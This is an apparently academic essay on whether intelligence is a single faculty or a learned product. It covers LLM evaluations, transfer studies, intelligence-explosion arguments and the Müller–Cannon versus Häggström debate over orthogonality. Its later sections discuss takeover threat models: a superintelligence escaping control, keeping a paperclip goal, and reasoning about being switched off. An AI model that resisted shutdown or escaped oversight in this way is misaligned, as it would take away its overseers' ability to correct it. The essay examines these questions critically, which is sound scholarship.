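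Any test-taker who occasionally slips, human or AI, would show some of that fall. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of being right on each try would get all five right only 86 per cent of the time. The researchers also built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general.

The type of mistake is harder to explain away. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A person who could contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would very rarely struggle to see what was in a simple picture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of profile "strange intelligence".

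Such a profile is consistent with the factor analyses. Suppose three models score 80, 90 and 100 in mathematics and 20, 25 and 30 in vision. The correlation between the two subjects is a perfect 1, because every 10 extra points in mathematics come with 5 extra points in vision. Yet all three models are excellent at mathematics and poor at vision. As with people, factor analysis only compares models with one another, so it misses a weakness that they all share. A common factor that accounts for 90 per cent of the variation therefore doesn't show that any model is well-rounded.

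The choice of tests also makes the models look more uniform. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, which is one reason they used the term "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence. Zhu left the only test involving images out of the main analysis because too few models had taken it. The main analyses therefore omitted the area where Kelly and colleagues found most of the errors.

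*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes another division, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems and learn from each result. Nobody can quickly check whether housing advice to a government was good, and experts may still disagree about it years later.

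The product view easily explains this gap, since it holds that skill grows where practice and feedback are plentiful. On the faculty view, a general capacity that had become strong enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis should also have improved the advice on housing. It may have done so, because the gap can grow even while both improve. Progress on open-ended tasks is also hard to measure, because there are no quick checks for them. The gap is therefore evidence that gains do not spread evenly, but it does not show that they fail to spread.

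### Does training in one field help in another?

Transfer is a more direct test. If training in mathematics strengthens a general capacity, a model should also improve at subjects that have little to do with mathematics. If training produces particular skills, it should help only where those skills apply, and it might even make the model worse elsewhere, because a network stores new skills in the same connections as old ones. Transfer also bears on whether machines already have general intelligence. Another commenter at Daily Nous, Will Conner, finds it plausible that a system must be able to transfer knowledge between fields to count as generally intelligent.

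Language models' training text covers nearly all the things they can do, so their wide range of abilities is not good evidence of transfer. Experiments that change one part of the training provide better evidence. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues trained fairly small models with and without computer code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and world knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent, relative to training on text alone. Jackson Petty and colleagues (2024) found that a higher proportion of code helped with mathematics and with tasks that require structured answers, but could make models worse at grammar and general knowledge. The two studies disagree about knowledge, but both found that code improved some abilities other than programming.

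Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics failed to transfer those gains to other fields. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other things, while training it by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, improved it in other fields too. Imitation also changed the model's internal representations much more.

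This is hard to explain on a simple version of either view. If any successful practice increased a general capacity, both methods should have increased it. But if transfer depended only on how much two subjects have in common, the method should not have made such a difference. Perhaps trial and error teaches habits useful in many subjects, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake, while imitation mostly teaches what a solution looks like. If so, models are more like pupils who learn widely useful methods at school than like S.F., whose practice with digits did not improve his memory for letters.

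Models can also fail to transfer knowledge between closely related questions. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, for example that a particular person had composed a certain piece of music. The models could say what the person had composed, but when asked who had composed the piece, they did no better than chance. They could make this inference when the fact was given in the conversation, but not when they had to recall it from training. These models were much weaker than today's, but they show that a system can have a general ability and still fail to apply it to some of its own knowledge.

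Developers could also teach a model a subject for which it has no preparation, an experiment that nobody can run on Anna. They could remove all the chemistry from a collection of text, train several models to different levels on the rest, and then give each the same chemistry textbook. If the models that were best at law and mathematics also learned chemistry fastest, they would have something like the general aptitude that Hand describes. But most of that aptitude would be a product of training, because a new network starts with random connections and can barely learn from a textbook.

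## Can intelligence be amplified if it has not been defined?

People can sometimes increase a thing long before they have a good theory of it. Engineers built increasingly powerful steam engines for over a century before physicists developed the modern concept of energy. They knew they were succeeding because they could measure how much water an engine lifted out of a mine. Anyone who argues that machines will amplify intelligence also needs something to measure, and writers have proposed several candidates, including the ability to choose correctly and skill at designing other machines.

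### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), wanted to build an intelligence amplifier without first settling what intelligence is. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) explains that "we have problems and we want answers". He compares people who look for a genius to solve society's problems with Romans who might have bred stronger slaves for their engineering work. The breakthrough in power came instead from Watt's steam engine. A modern workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, but he may command a thousand. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, Ashby writes, would give its user an IQ of a million.

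That figure is mistakenly based on the idea that IQ measures an amount, as horsepower does. An IQ score shows only how far someone is from the average, so a person who scores 140 does not have twice as much of anything as a person who scores 70.

Ashby's working definition is more useful. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he suggests that intellectual power may be equivalent to "power of appropriate selection". He points out that answers are easy to produce. A doodling child might happen to write cos²x + sin²x = 1, and by his calculation the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the same equation in code over 100,000 times a second. A mathematician differs from the child and the air by rejecting the wrong equations.

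Selection is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of possibilities. If Ashby chooses Green over Brown as his plumber, he makes a one-bit selection. That choice leads to a much larger one, of 15.6 bits, when his secretary finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory. In another of his examples, a man has to correct the temperature of a water bath 36,500 times a year, and each correction is a one-bit choice between heating and cooling. If he can make a thermostat using 1,000 bits of selection, he has amplified his power of selection about 36 times.

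A machine can therefore make selections that its designer could not. But it needs information to do so, which in these examples comes from the directory and the water. Ashby's *What is an intelligent machine?* states that brains and computers alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. Picking out one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so someone with only 5 bits will sometimes have to guess. Similarly, a machine that designs other machines has to find out which designs work, either by testing them or by reasoning from information it already has.

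Ashby thought this limit left plenty of room for amplification, because nature already does it. Genes cannot specify everything an adult mammal can do, so they build a brain that learns much of the rest from its surroundings. This fits a mixed view, in which people inherit an ability to learn and acquire most of their competence.

Bits are not a scale of intelligence, though. The secretary's search through the directory takes far more bits of selection than a surgeon's decision whether to operate, which is a single bit but may take years of training to get right. Ashby's account explains how a machine can outdo its maker at selecting, but calling the machine more intelligent overall requires deciding which selections matter and how much.

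### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and if people had designed it, it could design one better than itself.
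4. The new machine could do the same, and so could its successors, until they had left human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument is about performance at one activity, design, and does not assume that intelligence is a faculty. The first three steps more or less follow from his definition. The fourth is harder to justify, because the improvements might shrink with each new machine.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the reasoning more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI+ and that it will lead to AI++, unless a disaster, a lack of resources or a decision to stop prevents this. The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings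 a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers could design a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself.

Chalmers allows that the thesis may fail. A 10 per cent increase might lead to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares the two patterns, starting from an intelligence of 100 on an imaginary scale.

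| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

If each generation improves on the last by the same percentage, the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as their first designers by the forty-ninth generation, but if the percentage gain halves each time, their intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above the starting point.

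The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases would reach a limit. Chalmers replies in *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) that his argument stipulates a minimum gain in each generation, so anyone who expects gains to shrink towards zero is denying a premise rather than finding a mistake in the logic. That is correct, but the argument then depends on whether the premise is true. Chalmers agrees that the argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and says he was disappointed that none of his 26 commentators concentrated on it.

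Diminishing returns do not always produce a ceiling, either. If each generation's gain were 10 per cent divided by the generation's number (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), intelligence would grow without limit, but it would take over 600 generations to double. The outcome depends on how quickly returns diminish, which cannot be determined from Good's argument.

Chalmers also describes a parody of Good's argument, which a teacher suggested to him at a talk in Berkeley. A "superteacher" would surpass all existing teachers at every teaching activity. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, causing a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would expect this to happen. We may not know how to train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better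 at teaching. Chalmers suggests that the capacity of pupils' brains would eventually limit the process, and that designing AI may be different. It may well be, since engineers can replace a machine's hardware. But the parody shows that the form of Good's argument alone does not establish its conclusion.

### Explosions and scales

All these percentages depend on "10 per cent more intelligent" meaning something. If successive machines score 100, 110, 121 and 133.1 on one scale, each is 10 per cent ahead of the last. Replacing each score with its base-10 logarithm gives 2, 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124, which go up by about 0.041 each time. The machines and their order are the same, but the first set of scores curves upwards over time and the second rises in a straight line.

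Changing the scale can also make limited progress look like an explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, one of the inventors of the universal intelligence formula, imagines a world that consists only of chess. Perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1, and programs get steadily closer to it. If someone instead measures intelligence as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, then 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000. The new scores grow towards infinity even though the programs are getting only slightly closer to perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 more than another on that scale seems only a tiny bit more intelligent.

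Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another. He replies that the conclusion is interesting only if the measure agrees well enough with our intuitions. However, most people have no intuition about whether a person is ten times or ten thousand times as intelligent as a mouse. We have a reason to measure weight in kilograms rather than their logarithms, because two one-kilogram bags balance a two-kilogram bag. Nobody knows how to combine two minds so that the result is exactly twice as intelligent as either. An "explosion", if it means a curve of a certain shape, therefore presupposes a privileged scale that no one has found. This scale is needed in addition to a single ranking of intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel say does not exist.

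People who expect an explosion can avoid the difficulty by predicting dates. They might predict that the first machine to surpass all human designers will take a year to produce a successor that dominates it, that the next step will take a month, and that machines will outperform people at every task on some list within two years. Changing the scale used to measure intelligence would not change those dates. Such a prediction is testable and alarming, but it includes no claim about how many times more intelligent the machines would be.

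### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers realised that some critics would deny that intelligence is a single thing, or that anyone can measure it. A section of his paper titled "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence" tries to make the argument without the concept. It refers instead to two abilities, G and H. (His G can be any ability that meets certain conditions, and is not the psychologists' g.)

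G is self-amplifying, which means that a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. H is an ability we care about, such as the ability to do science, and a large enough increase in G will always produce some increase in H. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G will explode unless something interferes, and Chalmers concludes that H will explode with it.

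His example of G is programming ability, and his example of H is some specific kind of reasoning. Suppose that human programmers score 100 and can write a system that scores 110. That system programs 10 per cent better than they do, so it can write one at least 10 per cent better than their best, with a score of at least 121. The new system can write one that scores 133.1, and so on. If reasoning improves along with programming, the later systems will also reason far better than people.

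This is an advance on Good's version, because programming is clearly a skill, and one can believe that it amplifies itself without believing in a general faculty. However, its link with H is looser than it may seem. Suppose that every tenfold increase in programming ability adds one point to a score for reasoning. Reasoning then has no upper limit, which is all that Chalmers's formal definition of the link requires. But if programming ability improves by 10 per cent a generation, it grows exponentially while reasoning rises steadily, by one point about every 24 generations.

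Even if better programming always went with better science, law and diplomacy, the correlation would not require a faculty of general intelligence, which Chalmers wanted to avoid assuming. Thomson's dice showed that a correlation can arise without one. In today's language models, programming may go together with knowledge of law partly because developers train each new model on more text about both. If that is the reason, the correlation could disappear once a machine began to improve its programming by practising only on programs. A correlation among the systems people have built so far is therefore weak evidence about systems that machines would build.

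Chalmers has two replies. First, the correlation has to hold only for some type of system that we could build, not for all possible systems. Second, G need not correlate with H in the same system, as long as it correlates with the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a programmer who is bad at chess can write a program that beats her. Similarly, Chalmers says that better designers may not be happier but may be better at designing happy systems.

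This second reply shifts the question from which abilities go together in one mind to what a good designer can make. As Ashby's limit implies, the designer still needs information about each field, and better programming alone will not supply it where results are slow or hard to check, as in housing policy. The argument therefore does not require intelligence to be a faculty, but it leads to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense only if G improves performance in virtually every domain, which many people who doubt that intelligence is one thing will also doubt.

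An advantage of G is that researchers could try to measure it. They could give an AI system a fixed amount of data, computing power and time, and have it build a new system with no human help. The new system would then get the same assignment. After several rounds, the researchers could see whether each system was a better builder than the last, and whether the gains were growing or shrinking. The share of a company's code that AI writes is a much poorer measure, because AI could write all of it without the next system being any better or arriving any sooner.

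A simpler method would be to compare how long research teams take to reach a fixed target with and without AI. If one year's model cut the time from twelve months to six, and the next year's model cut it to three, AI would be speeding up research by an increasing factor. Months, unlike IQ points, can be added together. But this comparison would measure people and machines working together, so it would not show that the machines could do the research alone.

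### Hutter on what explodes

Hutter mostly agrees with Chalmers but complains that he "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence. It may be enough to say that something like intelligence exists and that the abilities correlated with it might explode, but that does not tell us what a society of such minds would be like or who would notice the explosion.

Hutter imagines minds living in a simulated world. If engineers speed up both the minds and their surroundings, the minds will notice no change, except that the outside world, if they can see it, will seem to slow down. People outside will see activity too fast to follow. They may eventually see only noise, because a message compressed as far as possible looks random. Hutter asks whether intelligence has increased if neither group notices an increase.

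Chalmers replies that an explosion would probably have effects outside the simulation, and that the inhabitants could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up. People outside could also test for an explosion by sending in a hard problem and timing how long a correct solution took to come back. A drop from years to minutes would be obvious, whatever they called it.

Hutter mainly argues that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. If a mind speeds up while its surroundings stay the same, it can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to what it can do with the same information. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a related objection from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human chess player, no matter how fast it thinks.

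Speeding up a dog's mind would not give it abilities it lacks, but speed makes an enormous difference to a mind that already has the relevant ability. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would be odd to deny that this being was superintelligent just because a human could have had each of its thoughts. Chalmers suggests separating gains in speed from gains due to better methods, and then stipulating which count as gains in intelligence.

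Speed could also make up for diminishing returns. Chalmers discusses an old argument in which computers take over the design of computers. They double their speed in two years, then in one year because they are working twice as fast, then in six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which point speed would in theory be infinite. Physics rules that out, but computers could become much faster before they reached physical limits. A machine only 21 per cent more intelligent than its designers, on some reasonable scale, could still achieve far more than they did if it thought a thousand times faster.

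Hutter's preferred definition, universal intelligence, has a maximum score, which seems to make an intelligence explosion impossible. He thinks one might still be possible in practice. He doubts that humans are close to the maximum, though he says he cannot rule it out. Even near the maximum, a tiny difference could decide which machine prevails, as a split second can decide a race.

### Bostrom's three forms

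Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways in which a system could greatly surpass us:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, Bostrom writes, a simulated brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence is the group form already mentioned, made up of many lesser minds.
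- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in a qualitative sense. Bostrom illustrates this by comparing people with other animals, which lack complex language and are poor at long-term planning.

The product view easily allows for amplification of speed. A computer that runs a learned skill 10,000 times faster still has that skill, and it can also acquire new ones faster, at least when it does not have to wait for experiments. Engineers can measure speed with a clock, so they do not need a theory of intelligence to increase it.

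It also allows for the second, collective superintelligence, which extends what human institutions already do. This kind is harder to measure, though. Hutter notes that ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single ants and bees, but that there seems to be no clear link between the number of people making a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

Quality superintelligence is the form most affected by the dispute between the two views. On the faculty view, it could be much more of the capacity that people have and dogs mostly lack. The product view allows it in a different sense. A person who knows calculus can solve problems that a faster thinker who knows only arithmetic cannot, and this seems to be a difference in quality, even though it comes from learning. A machine might similarly learn concepts that no human has. The product view rules out only a machine whose superiority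 came from an unlearned, all-purpose capacity.

Bostrom argues that the differences between speed, collective and quality superintelligence matter less in the long run, because any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. This resembles Chalmers's point that a designer need not have an ability in order to produce it. On this view, a purely fast or collective superintelligence could lead to one of higher quality, but only if it can design a system with abilities it lacks.

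### Knowledge that compounds

If intelligence is mostly a product, it may be able to grow without a machine redesigning its own mind, because knowledge can help produce more knowledge. An ordinary doctor today can cure infections that killed the patients of the best physicians in 1800. She is probably no cleverer than they were, but she has inherited the discoveries made since then, which also make it easier to discover new drugs.

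AlphaGo Zero is a small-scale example of a machine doing this alone. It searched ahead to find better moves than its neural network would have picked without searching. It then trained the network to pick those moves, which gave the next search a better starting point. After many rounds it was superhuman at Go, because what it learned in each round made later learning more effective, even though its learning method stayed the same.

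Ashby wrote in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* that past experience shortens a search by showing where the solution is unlikely to be. In his example, 40 of 114 squares are solutions. If they are scattered at random, a searcher needs about 3.6 attempts on average to find one. If experience has shown that they cluster in certain areas, the average falls to about 2.4.

Whether such growth would explode again depends on returns. Suppose a society of machines has 100 units of knowledge and adds 5 in a year. If discoveries keep pace with the stock of knowledge, it will add 20 a year once it has 400 units, and growth will continue at 5 per cent. If discoveries rise only with the square root of the stock, it will add 10 a year at that point, and growth will have slowed to 2.5 per cent. Knowledge would still increase indefinitely, and by ever larger amounts, but at a falling rate. (Units of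 knowledge are as hard to define as units of intelligence, so these figures only illustrate the pattern.)

This kind of growth resembles the self-improvement that Chollet saw in civilisation as a whole. Machines that think faster and copy discoveries instantly could speed it up a great deal, though they would still have to wait for slow experiments. A machine might also use its knowledge to discover a better way to learn, which would improve something much like a faculty.

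### Thorstad on the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad, unlike critics who attack the concept, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach human levels of it. He objects that nobody has given good reasons to expect it to grow as fast, and for as long, as the singularity hypothesis claims.

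An intelligence explosion would require extraordinary growth. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to increase a thousandfold, which is too slow for most descriptions of an explosion. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Curves like this have misled people before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and there are now a little over 8 billion people.

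Thorstad thinks that the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion, and he gives several reasons to expect progress in AI to slow down:

- Good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If machines could do nine-tenths of a research project instantly but could not speed up the rest, the project would still take a tenth of the original time.
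- Progress depends on energy, materials and factories, and finally on the laws of physics.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources that go into it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

The argument that ideas get harder to find is strong but incomplete, because a field can keep up its pace by adding researchers. Thorstad reports that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving at the same rate because companies spent vastly more on research. AI systems that do research would be easy to copy, so their numbers might grow fast enough to offset the difficulty of finding ideas, at least until hardware ran short. Thorstad's reasons still put the burden of proof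 on those who expect an intelligence explosion, as he intends, because they have to show that the number of AI researchers would grow fast enough.

The argument about resources depends on the scale used to measure progress. Thorstad cites a study in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in several fields, including chess and Go, where strength was measured by Elo rating. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. A player 400 points ahead of an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player 800 points ahead should score about a hundred. If a program gains 400 points in every generation, its rating rises linearly, while its expected scoring ratio against the original program multiplies by ten each time. Neither description is more correct. Thorstad is right to ask his opponents which notion of intelligence they are using, but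 his own evidence also depends on the answer.

The lack of a definition also affects Bostrom's formula, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If there is no agreed unit, there is no fact about whether recalcitrance is rising or falling. Thorstad's main complaint is instead that many of Bostrom's scenarios, such as training a system on a larger library, are plausible ways to make some progress but give no reason to expect rapid progress to continue.

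Thorstad's most damaging criticism is of Chalmers. Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis by remarking that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns will stay high for many generations. He adds that the example concerns design ability, whereas the thesis concerns intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, as he does with G, but Thorstad also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person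 was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything.

Thorstad's case is much weaker against more modest kinds of amplification. He accepts that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Bostrom's definition does not require a machine to become superintelligent within 18 months or to be thousands of times more intelligent than people on any scale. If human performance in most fields is well below what is possible, a few such advances might be enough to meet the definition.

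## Do arguments about superintelligence change the meaning of intelligence midway?

Some critics think that the best-known argument for fearing superintelligence equivocates, meaning that it uses "intelligence" in different senses at different steps. If so, the argument could fail even if each use of the word is clear. The same mistake appears in the argument that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false, because crows have dark feathers. "Light" means "not heavy" in the first premise and "not dark" in the second.

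### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The philosophers Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction.

They call the claim about control the singularity claim. The claim about goals is the orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals (things an agent wants for their own sake) on the other, and argues that more or less every point represents a possible agent. A superintelligence might want only to calculate the decimals of pi, or to make as many paperclips as possible. If it also escaped control, it might take the resources that people need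 to live.

Müller and Cannon accept both claims only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They think the singularity claim requires general intelligence, which for them includes the ability to question whether a task is worth doing. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but isn't dangerous, because it evaluates only moves on a board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it cannot win if someone turns it off. People also reason about things outside a game, for example when an adult lets a child win because a pleasant afternoon matters more.

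They argue that the orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. Bostrom's 2012 paper supports this reading, since it defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The table applies each meaning of intelligence to each claim.

| Meaning in the singularity claim | Meaning in the orthogonality thesis | Müller and Cannon's verdict |
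|---|---|---|
| General | Instrumental | Both claims are true, but the conclusion does not follow |
| General | General | The orthogonality thesis is false |
| Instrumental | Instrumental | The singularity claim is false |

They reject orthogonality for general intelligence because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide it was a waste of a life, and a machine that far exceeded people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. To defend the argument, they write, one must imagine an improved AlphaGo that can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second.

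Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument for existential risk. The first assumes that no goal is better than any other, so a superintelligence would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. The second assumes that it might discover what is right but have no motivation to do it. They reply that people who warn of extinction have neither stated nor defended the first assumption, and that the second raises hard questions about whether moral insight can exist without motivation. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, though they acknowledge that they may have made a mistake and that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage.

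### Häggström's paperclip machine

The mathematician Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. He starts from four explanations Müller and Cannon offer for why a superintelligence might keep a bizarre goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, able to but not inclined to, unwilling to revise them after reflecting, or unwilling to act on the revised goals.

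Häggström argues that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its final goals, because by definition it can do the kinds of thinking that people can. He also rules out that it would fail to act on its conclusions, because an AI's goals just are whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks it is an open question how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and that the answer may depend on its design. His main argument is about what would happen when it did.

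Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Since its goal is still to make paperclips, it will compare them by how many paperclips each would lead to, and it will nearly always keep the goal it already has.

There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that orders the machine to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the machine obeys, the other AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. So the machine gives up its final goal for the sake of paperclips. Bostrom describes a milder case, in which an agent makes keeping its word a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals. Instrumental reasoning can therefore include reflecting on final goals and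 even changing them.

Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the idea that some thoughts are inaccessible to the Go machine. It could mean that the machine cannot consider whether a statement is true, or only that it cannot conclude that the statement is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is a ball of green cheese. Similarly, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", a superintelligent Go player would see that keeping a promise is not better than breaking it, other things being equal. If "better" means "causes less suffering", the machine can agree that keeping promises is better and still break them, because it does not care about suffering.

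The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something else all along, such as making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a final goal can stay fixed, which is part of what he is defending. He argues that intelligence alone would give a machine good goals only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them would act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström doubts that they all hold but does not rule it out, so he thinks this possibility reduces the risk without removing it.

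### Being able to reflect and being inclined to change

Grace teaches ethics and can state the case against eating meat better than any of her vegetarian students, but she eats beef. She has an excellent ability to reflect on what she does but little disposition to change it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires an ability like Grace's, if ethics is one of the "domains of interest", but no particular disposition. The same performance-based definition can therefore be used in both claims.

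One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports this. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, and general intelligence to the general of an army, who keeps redefining the problem and may lose a battle to win the war. But the general can take a much wider view than the soldier without questioning the aim of winning the war, and a machine that could do the same might already be very hard to control.

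Cannon invited criticism of the paper in a post on the website LessWrong, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One commenter borrowed an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who compares chess with suicide chess, in which the aim is to lose. The rules are nearly the same, and someone who understands them perfectly still has to decide which game to play. Another commenter offered a version of AIXI, the imaginary program with the highest universal intelligence, as a superintelligence whose goal never changes. A critic replied that AIXI does not reason about its goals, so it cannot show what would happen to a system that does. This objection seems right, and it means AIXI illustrates only the instrumental version of the thesis, which Müller and Cannon already accept.

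Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defines a superhuman AI by performance, as one that exceeds the best human at all or almost all tasks, and still defends a version of the orthogonality thesis. If engineers could build an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of any action, they could connect it to an AI of ordinary human ability that wants paperclips. This second AI would ask the oracle which action would produce the most paperclips, and then take it. Together the two would form a superintelligent system that wants paperclips. Even if the oracle knew all of moral philosophy, the second AI would have no reason to ask about it.

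Anyone who thinks that superintelligence guarantees good goals therefore has to explain either why nobody could build such an oracle or why nobody could use it this way. But Armstrong is arguing only about which systems are possible. He accepts that developers will probably aim at a narrow range of goals, and offers the thesis mainly as a warning that they cannot rely on intelligence to supply the right ones.

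Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their goals, but many of these revisions change only the means to a further goal. Someone who wants chocolate may change her mind after reading how much fat it contains, because she wants to be thin more than she wants chocolate. Final goals can change too. Bostrom mentions people who do not much like children but decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. But these parents do not acquire the new goal by becoming more intelligent.

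*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If AI systems also acquire their abilities and values together, engineers may be unable to combine the two however they like. But the resulting values might still not be acceptable to people.

Müller and Cannon's charge is most convincing if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that such facts would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. Bostrom answers that an agent could be perfect at instrumental reasoning but lack some faculty needed to understand morality. This answer works with the meaning of "intelligence" in his 2012 paper, but by the definition in his 2014 book, a machine that could not understand morality would be worse than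 people in an important domain. To keep his answer, Bostrom would have to treat ethics as one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

### Fodor's three meanings

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), James Fodor makes a similar but broader charge against Bostrom's book. He finds three meanings of "intelligence" in it: the ability to do most or all cognitive tasks that humans can do; a quantity on a single scale, like IQ; and skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He thinks no single meaning makes all the main steps in Bostrom's argument plausible.

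| Bostrom's step | Broad ability | Single quantity | Planning skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence grows very quickly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| The machine gains every "superpower" | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It has an absurd goal | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Its goals never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

The argument for rapid growth begins, like Good's, with broad ability, which includes skill at designing AI. But Bostrom's equation for growth treats intelligence as a single quantity. Fodor objects that broad ability may consist of many separate skills, with no single variable to put into the equation. (Chalmers's restatement avoids this problem by referring to a specific self-amplifying ability.)

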